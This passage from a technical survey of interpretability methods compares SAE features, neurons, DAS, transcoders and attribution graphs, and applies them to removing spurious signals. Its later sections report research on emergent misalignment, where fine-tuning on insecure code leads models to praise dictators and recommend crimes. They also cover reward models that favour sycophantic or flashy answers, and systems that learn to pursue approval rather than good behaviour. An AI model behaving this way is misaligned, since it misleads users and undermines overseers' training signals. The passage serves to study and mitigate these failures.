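The neuron baseline was also weak. To change the country at layer 1, its mask replaced 89% of the entries, which gave the right country 96% of the time but kept the continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask replaced 12% of the entries and succeeded in 48% of cases. Both solutions are close to the trivial strategies, and the best SAE only matched them. The DAS result shows that GPT-2 Small has directions that separate the two facts.

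### The same comparison on more tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using larger models and SAEs released for them. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. For addition, it carries a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. Replacing the carry in "17+25" with the carry from "30+47", which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of replacements after which the language model gives the same output as the causal model.

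The table gives averages over layers, with Gemma-2-2B before the slash and Llama-3.1-8B after it. The multiple-choice questions come from school science tests, and the three city attributes are from RAVEL.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Letter of the answer | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
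| Continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| Country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
| Carried one | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |

SAE features do worse than neurons in every row, by a lot for multiple-choice questions and by a little for cities. At each method's best layer, features are one point ahead for continent and language in Gemma-2-2B. Still, these results don't suggest that features are better units than neurons. It is also possible to do better than DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved substantially by using nonlinear functions.

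### Naming the variable in advance

Defenders of SAEs can reply that DAS solves an easier problem, because someone first has to name the variable, write the causal model and construct pairs of inputs that differ in the right way. Circuit discovery is supposed to help when nobody knows the variables. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an upper reference point for performance. Makelov and colleagues concede that tests based on human-chosen variables could miss a useful dictionary organised around other variables.

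The reply explains why features did worse than DAS, but not why they failed to beat neurons. Both MIB and Chaudhary and Geiger's test selected features and neurons the same way, using a mask trained on the named variable. A person can also read a feature's label and form a hypothesis from it, which the mask comparison does not measure.

The results for addition show why that could matter. When the methods were used to find the carried 1, results were at chance for every method on Gemma-2-2B and only somewhat better on Llama-3.1-8B. The methods may have failed, or these models may not add by carrying. If they don't, a test that starts from the carried 1 can't show how they do add.

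### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Circuit research has moved away from ordinary SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a vector but doesn't show how the model computed it. A feature of an MLP block's output typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the feature's connection to earlier features varies with the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input using a wider layer in which few features are active at a time. A transcoder approximates the block's computation and can replace the block.

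This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 3, and the dot product of its direction with a later feature's encoder weights is 0.4. The earlier feature then directly adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the later feature's input. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for all texts. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

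In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they replaced all MLP blocks of the smaller model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50% for this kind of replacement.

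To study a single prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in and fix the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each attention head draws on) and normalisation factors at their original values. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder works in the same way as the model.

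The researchers draw an attribution graph from this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. Its edges are products like the 1.2 above, plus effects that pass through the fixed attention patterns. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

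For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path that computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum, which together give 95. The graph has no separate step for carrying a one, and nobody had to name its variables beforehand. MIB did not test this model, but defenders of unsupervised features have this kind of finding in mind.

### Checking the graphs, and what they leave out

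A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test these on the original model. They set a group of features to the negative of its usual value, keep attention patterns fixed, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one test, the model had to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they negated the features for the number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, negating the features for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

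The evidence supports the broad steps of a graph better than its individual edges. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. A stricter test compared how the local model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. Their responses were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The checks on individual graphs were also lenient, since the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

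The graphs leave out some computations entirely. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the model to predict "Sally". It doesn't show why the model drew on that word, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For the same reason, graphs of multiple-choice questions don't show how the model finds the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

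Error nodes can also hide the parts of a circuit that researchers want to explain. When a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. With open models, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to errors. But these scores are averages and may not hold for unusual prompts, where transcoders are likely to do worst.

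The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question concerns someone well known. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A researcher already needs some idea of what to look for to choose such a pair, so the approach loses part of its advantage over supervised methods.

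### Neurons inside the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders much better than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that this depends on how the neurons are used. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. This did worse than a transcoder until they trained one linear map to correct the block's output. With this map, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the activations were less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems not to affect the output.

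Many transcoder features were also copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In 13 public transcoders, such features made up a large share of all feature activations in late layers, often more than half. When they trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared both times. About half of these recurring features matched one of the MLP block's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

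Transcoders still capture some things that single neurons don't. The researchers tested 1,500 common two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that responds to the phrase for 75.6% of them, but a neuron for almost none. Another feature combined a few neurons with mixed meanings into a clean representation of "red". It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such features. Most of this work concerns transcoders for single layers, and features match neurons much less often in early layers, so the results don't show that Anthropic's graphs are really graphs of neurons. But the choice of neuron baseline matters here as much as it did for the agreement circuits.

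### Features for functions

RAVEL tests for features that carry a piece of information, such as a country. A circuit may also need parts that perform an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt contains. Hoang and colleagues call the two kinds value-like and pointer-like, and searched for both in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

For the operations they used four tasks: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating words after a few examples. They selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different prompts. This excludes features tied to particular words. They then ablated the selected features together, leaving the SAE error in place, on examples that the model normally gets right. As a control, they ablated equally many other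 features with similar activity. The TopK SAE gave these results:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Arbitrary labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Made-up rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

A few features can thus matter a great deal for an operation, although the effects were smaller for an SAE with the standard ReLU design. None of these features was among the 2,828 that a RAVEL mask selected from the same SAE for changing a city's country. A dictionary's score on facts about cities is therefore weak evidence of whether it contains features like these.

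Like most features in these SAEs, the copying features rarely shift the output in a consistent direction. Only three of the 239 that Hoang and colleagues selected across three types of SAE did so. This would be expected, since a feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Features selected for facts about cities had more orderly effects, but their effects usually spanned several directions too. A label such as "promotes the word apple" in a circuit diagram would be wrong for most prompts in which a copying feature is active. The study covers one layer of one model, and the researchers ablated each set of features as a whole, so it is unknown which features in a set are necessary.

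## Removing a gender shortcut from a classifier

Classifiers often rely on spurious signals, which help predict the labels in the training data but are irrelevant to the intended task. For example, if most of the pneumonia X-rays in a collection come from one hospital, a classifier can do well by recognising that hospital's images. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to remove such signals. A person picks out the irrelevant features in a classifier's circuit and ablates them.

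Most other remedies need labelled examples in which the signal doesn't predict the label, such as pneumonia X-rays from other hospitals. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples are available. Marks and colleagues are thinking partly of AI systems trained on human approval. If evaluators approve of all good behaviour and nothing else during training, approval and good behaviour predict the reward equally well, so nobody can tell from the training data which one a system has learned to pursue.

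### Male professors and female nurses

The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could reach perfect accuracy by using profession, gender or any mixture of the two. Their test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that uses gender alone is right only half the time.

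The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, the small model from the agreement experiments. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through the model, averaged the residual stream over all tokens at the end of the second-to-last layer, and trained the probe on this average. The language model itself stayed fixed. SHIFT then takes four steps:

1. Find the features that influence the classifier. The researchers estimated the indirect effect of setting each feature to zero, with the negative log probability of the right label as the output measure. The resulting circuit had 67 features.
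2. Judge each feature. The researchers looked at the texts from a general corpus that activate it most, and at the words whose probability changes most when it is ablated. One feature responds to female-related words in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to profession. Another responds to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In total they judged 55 features irrelevant and kept 12.
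3. Ablate the 55 irrelevant features whenever the classifier runs.
4. If desired, retrain the probe on the same biographies with the features still ablated.

Although the training data in the last step is as misleading as before, the probe has mainly profession left to learn from, because the activations now contain little information about gender. Retraining also lets the probe adjust to activations that the ablation has changed.

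| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Gender accuracy treats the classifier's output as a guess about gender, with "nurse" counting as "female". The ideal score is 50%, which is chance. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. It matters because a good average can hide a group that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced data with the right labels.

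Profession and gender accuracy together show how the original classifier worked. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the second pair, every wrong answer about profession is a right answer about gender. Since the groups are equally large:

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

On a test set balanced by profession and gender, the original classifier predicts profession with 61.9% accuracy, and its predictions match gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classifies 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses, so it is mostly detecting gender. SHIFT, which removes features that a human judges irrelevant to profession, changes these two accuracies to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining the classifier afterwards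 raises them to 95.1% and 91.1%. The classifier then does about as well as the oracle, which was trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the spurious signal in advance. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the people who judged the features had also built the training set and knew that the signal was gender. A newcomer would probably have noticed it too, since many of the 67 features respond to gendered pronouns or names, but might have missed a subtler signal.

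### The concept bottleneck, the skylines and the methods left out

Concept bottleneck probing is the only competing method in the table that uses the same labels as SHIFT. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for classifying medical images. They chose 20 keywords related to the task, such as "nurse", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took a vector for each from Pythia-70M's activations. They then trained a probe using only each biography's cosine similarities to these 20 vectors. This raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.3%, a large gain for a method that needs only a list of words and no SAE. But its accuracy on female professors and male nurses was only about 73%. The probe still receives some information about gender, perhaps because the model associates some of the keywords with women or men.

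The researchers also tried to run SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they couldn't interpret the neurons. One neuron, for instance, responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens with capital letters or digits. They then gave the neuron-based method an advantage by using the balanced data to find the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and set these to their average values. Even so, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

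This supports the view that people can read and select features, but it is weaker evidence that neurons can't be used to remove the gender shortcut. In the agreement experiments, researchers had to ablate hundreds of neurons to match the effect of a few features, so a limit of 55 puts neurons at a disadvantage. Marks and colleagues also used a kind of neuron that Arora and colleagues later found to be a poor choice.

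For the feature skyline, the researchers used the balanced data instead of human judgement to choose which features to ablate, taking the 55 in the circuit with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The result was 88.5%, the same as with human judgement. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were highly informative. However, both selections contain 55 of the same 67 features, so they must share at least 43. Ablating 55 of the 67 at random would be a more informative control, but the comparison doesn't include one.

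The skyline's worst-group figure of 62.9% is also inconsistent with its other two figures. Those imply an average of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses, so neither group can be below 68.4%. Male professors and female nurses average 92.8%, so both of those groups must be above 85%. Either one of the three figures is wrong or they come from different samples, so the table doesn't establish that human judgement did better than the skyline for the worst group.

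Marks and colleagues left out most of the established methods for this problem because they need labels that separate gender from profession. Some of them give more weight to groups that the classifier gets wrong. Others find a direction for gender in the activations and erase it. In the training data, the difference in average activation between women and men is also the difference between nurses and professors, so erasing this direction would also remove information about profession.

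The exclusion follows from how the researchers defined the problem, but many practical situations are less strict. Someone who has recognised gender as the spurious signal can collect other texts about men and women and compute a gender direction from them. SHIFT also uses outside text to interpret the features, although that text needs no labels.

### Solving the task with a word list

The more damaging criticism is that the task is too easy. Ten of the 55 ablated features come from the SAE on the model's embeddings. A token's embedding depends only on the token and not on its context, so an embedding feature amounts to a set of words. Ablating these ten alone does nearly as much as ablating all 55, and it does more than ablating the other 45:

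| Change to the classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate all 55 features and retrain | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words, then train at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The method in the last row uses no SAE. It deletes pronouns such as "she" and "his" and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies. A probe then trained on male professors and female nurses does as well as SHIFT with retraining. The task hardly needs a language model, since with another model, a probe trained only on averaged embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletions.

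The comparison is more favourable to SHIFT at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues trained their probe. Deleting the words gives only 86.5% there, less than SHIFT achieves with or without retraining. The 93.7% figure comes from layer 1, and someone who had only the misleading training data would have no obvious way of knowing that layer 1 was the better choice. Even so, the task is a weak test of SAEs, because an SAE whose features only recognised individual words could pass it. The task may also explain why people rated the features from this classifier as more interpretable than those from the agreement circuit, since a feature that responds to "she" is very easy to describe.

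So the criticism refutes the claim that Bias in Bios shows a practical use for SAEs, but it doesn't refute SHIFT. To delete the gendered words, a person has to know that gender is the problem, and reading the circuit is one way of finding out. There are simpler ways on these biographies. For example, a classifier based on word counts would probably give "she" and "he" some of its largest weights, which anyone could read off. The critics blame the dataset, not the method. They would count it as real evidence if someone used SHIFT to build a better deception detector, or a reward model that doesn't favour flattery, and it outperformed what simpler methods could achieve. Meanwhile, SAEBench has turned an automated version of SHIFT into a benchmark score.

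A better test needs a spurious signal that no list of words can capture.

### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), Casademunt, Juang, Marks and colleagues instead look for SAE features that represent an unwanted concept and ablate them while fine-tuning a language model. Because the later layers never receive the concept, training can't reduce the loss by relying on it. The method later became known as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT).

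One way to do this is to project the concept's direction out of the activations. For a direction v of length one, each activation vector x becomes:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

Projecting out a feature's direction removes more than ablating the feature does. In the earlier example, x was (3, 2) and feature 3 had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2.5. Ablating the feature gave (1.5, 0), which still has a component of 0.9 along the feature's direction. Projecting the direction out gives (0.96, −0.72), which has none. The projection therefore also removes the part of the concept that other features or the SAE error carry.

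The first task again involved a spurious correlation with gender. Casademunt and colleagues report that their method completely removed the correlation and that the model did well on out-of-distribution data.

The second task, double multiple choice, puts two questions in each prompt, and the model should answer one and ignore the other. Suppose one question is about grammar and the other about sport, and the right answer to both is B. A model that learns to answer the sport question gets the same training score as one that learns to answer the grammar question, and the two behave differently only when the answers differ. The method produced the intended behaviour in 12 of 16 versions of this task. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a second account of the work, reports that ablating features chosen for their meaning succeeded in 13 of 17 cases over both tasks, significantly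 more than random ablations did.

Double multiple choice is harder than Bias in Bios because the model has to keep two tasks separate, not just ignore some pronouns. But it is still artificial, since anyone who knows which question the model should ignore can delete that question from the prompt.

### Emergent misalignment

The third experiment is much harder to dismiss this way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may praise dictators and recommend crimes when people ask it about other things, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The spurious signal is therefore not in the code itself, and there is no list of words that could be deleted to remove it. A common explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would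 write such code and takes on that character in general.

The experiment aimed to train a model to write insecure code without making it misaligned on other subjects. Casademunt and colleagues tried two kinds of directions, SAE features and principal components. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most, and they can be found with a standard calculation instead of a trained dictionary.

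The figures in the table come from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues compared both versions with their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers. Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of the test prompts.

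| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Principal components ablated | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| SAE features ablated | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal components removed seven eighths of the misaligned answers, compared with two fifths for SAE features. SAE features preserved slightly more of the trained skill, about 88% of the gain from fine-tuning compared with 83%, but that doesn't make up for leaving most of the misalignment in place. Principal components, which take much less compute to find, therefore beat SAE features on the only one of the three tasks where a word list doesn't help.

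Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object to ablating the concept at all. A model may need its idea of a malicious programmer for legitimate purposes, including writing the insecure code that the task asks for. In their view, one should only stop fine-tuning from making the model rely on the concept more than before. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix, given by two vectors u and v of length one. It then discards this model and fine-tunes the original again. At every step it removes the part of the gradient g that points in the same direction:

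g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The bracket ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of uvᵀ the gradient contains, so no one has to label a concept or interpret a feature. This seems to remove the main advantage of SHIFT and its successors, which is that they can handle a signal nobody anticipated, but GRASP works only if the spurious signal dominates the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the signal is much the same in every training example and surprising to the original model, while the task consists of many different skills. If the task is simple, the strongest direction may be the task itself. The calculation would not reveal this, so a person would still have to work out what the direction represents.

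### Random directions and better-chosen features

SAE features can do much better on emergent misalignment when researchers select them by their effects. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then identified the middle-layer features whose activation had changed most. They kept a feature only if adding its direction to the original model made that model more misaligned and subtracting it from the misaligned model made that model less so. They then ranked the remaining features by the strength of these effects and selected 20.

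They next fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For features that had become more active, it is:

λ × Σ max(0, z_new − z_old)²

Here z_old is a feature's activation in the original model, z_new is its activation in the model under training, and λ sets the strength. A feature whose activation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.09 before multiplication by λ, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.3 adds nothing. For features that had become less active, the two activations swap places in the formula.

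The same 20 features worked for six other kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. On average, misaligned answers fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features, or features selected only because their activation had changed a lot, had a partial effect or none. The method also gave a better trade-off than four other methods, including steering the model during training and penalising any departure from the original model's outputs. None of the four applies the same penalty to directions found without an SAE, such as principal components, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the SAE's dictionary and how much to the careful selection of features.

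Misalignment also gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even under strong penalties. Their tests suggest that the model learned to use other directions, at or before the same layer, that the 20 features don't cover. Also penalising newly discovered features kept misalignment lower.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that preventing emergent misalignment doesn't require an SAE. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the activations gave a small set of directions. When Nadaf projected these out during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When he projected out the same number of random directions instead, the rate was 27.5%.

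However, the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf points out that this score depends on the same ratings as the misalignment measure, so the two are hard to separate. Even so, his intervention looks far less selective than the penalty on SAE features. It also requires someone to guess beforehand that recklessness is the relevant concept.

Random directions fail or help only a little in all of these experiments, so the choice of direction matters. But the experiments don't show that the direction has to come from an SAE.

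### Reward models that prefer good formatting

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, confident or neatly formatted answers whether or not they are right, the language model learns to produce such answers. SHIFT is therefore a natural fit for reward models, and two studies from 2026 use similar methods.

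In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They selected, without human judgment, the ten SAE features whose activity increased most strongly and consistently on the Markdown version, and ablated them in six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The feature descriptions and examples they checked afterwards fit Markdown formatting, and one feature, for example, responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

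The test asks the reward model to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In easy pairs the right answer has the better formatting, in hard pairs the wrong one does, and in normal pairs the formatting is the same. Averaged over the six models, the accuracies were:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reward model | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features ablated | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
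| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Ablating the features helped with hard pairs and did little damage to normal ones. The reward model did worse on easy pairs, as expected, because it can no longer use formatting when that happens to favor the correct choice. The gap between easy and hard pairs, a rough measure of the bias, shrank from 42 to 30 points, so most of the bias remains.

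Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires SAEs, because the method in the last row ruined the reward models. That method is crude. It takes the average activation for Markdown answers minus the average for plain ones and subtracts the result from every activation vector, including those for plain text. In two of the six models, accuracy was about 20% on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones, so these models seem to have come to strongly prefer plain text. Projecting the difference out, as Nadaf did with his directions, would have been a fairer comparison.

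The word-level criticism of Bias in Bios also applies here. The features are concentrated in layers 1 to 3 and respond to visible symbols. The main comparison omits the obvious baseline of stripping the Markdown from both answers before the reward model scores them. In a further test, the researchers added polite phrases to wrong answers, which lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Ablating features raised it to 66.0%, but a person could find and delete polite phrases too.

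Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, address some less superficial preferences, including one for answers that sycophantically agree with the user. They train an encoder and decoder much like an SAE's, but reserve one unit for each attribute on a fixed list, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They use labels and rewritten answers to train each unit to represent its attribute. For each attribute, they then compute a correction to the reward model's last layer, the linear function that turns an activation vector into a score. The method selects the corrections that matter most for a new set of answers, without using information about which answers are better.

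Across five reward models, the method improved accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, larger gains than those from two methods that retrain the reward model. Language models that Liu and colleagues trained with one of the corrected reward models became less wordy and less sycophantic, and their answers were about as good as before. This is closer to a safety-relevant use than anything done with Bias in Bios. But the researchers supplied the units' meanings, so the method can't reveal a bias that isn't on the list.

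## Feature probes against ordinary linear probes

SHIFT needs a person to read a classifier's features and decide which ones it may use. A simpler proposal is to skip the human review and train a probe on only a few features, in the hope that this limit alone will keep the probe from relying on the wrong things. This is called a sparse probe, and k is the number of features it may use.

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights. With a hundred training examples, it can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so it can easily learn chance patterns in the training data. A probe with 16 features has far fewer ways to do this. If those features represent concepts like violence or threats, the probe should also keep working when the wording, language or source of the text changes.

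A probe restricted to SAE features has less information than one trained on the full activation vector. The SAE computes its features from that vector, so they add no information, and the SAE's reconstruction error shows that they lose some. An ordinary probe should therefore perform better when there is plenty of clean training data. Feature probes were expected to perform better when the training data is poor or the test data differs from it.

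Two studies from early 2025 tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder features outperform ordinary linear probes, and found that they mostly don't. The studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

### 113 datasets and a toolkit of probes

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and trained probes on the residual stream at layer 20, using only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. They repeated the core experiments with Llama-3.1-8B.

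To build the feature probes, they ranked an SAE's features by how much the average activation differed between positive and negative training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

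The metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between yes and no.

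The obvious way to compare methods is to count the datasets on which a feature probe has the best test score. Kantamneni and colleagues used a stricter rule, which they call the quiver of arrows. For each dataset, they choose the baseline with the best score on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods) and record its score on the test data. They then add the feature probes to the toolkit and choose again in the same way. The difference between the two test scores is what the feature probes contributed. These invented figures show why this matters:

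| Probe | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 16 features | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 128 features | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The best test score is 0.89 with feature probes and 0.88 without them, but someone with a real task can't choose a probe by its test score. They would pick the 128-feature probe because it did best in validation, and it scores 0.87 on the test, 0.01 lower than they would have got without feature probes. Counting wins also favors a method tried in many variants, since one of them will probably score highest by luck, and it treats a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.1.

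The rule is biased against features, because adding several feature probes makes it more likely that one gets a lucky validation score and then does worse on test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but features also did worse when they compared the best feature probe directly with the baseline. They used test scores to choose the SAEs and values of k, however, which slightly favours features.

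### Scarce, skewed, mislabelled and shifted data

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for feature probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Toolkit with and without features | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in average AUROC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without features | No meaningful gain at any size |
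| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without features | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One feature probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with 300 altered test examples each | One feature probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The toolkit rule doesn't work for label noise and distribution shift, because the validation data no longer resembles the test data. The researchers compared two fixed methods there instead. In the difficult conditions, the toolkit used feature probes on up to 40 datasets because they did better in validation, but they didn't improve the test results.

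The shifted datasets contained translations, altered names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of two language tests. For the "living room" dataset, the researchers trained on English sentences and tested on French ones. The most relevant feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. The English data could not have revealed that the feature was narrower than its label.

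Feature probes might also fail because some of their features are spurious. To check, the researchers took three probes with eight features each and asked a language model to rank the features by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a logical entailment task. These gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious features were not the main problem.

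Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. They describe their study as one carefully evaluated data point, not a verdict on SAEs as a whole. Probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and they concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage in probing.

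### Classifiers that read the whole prompt

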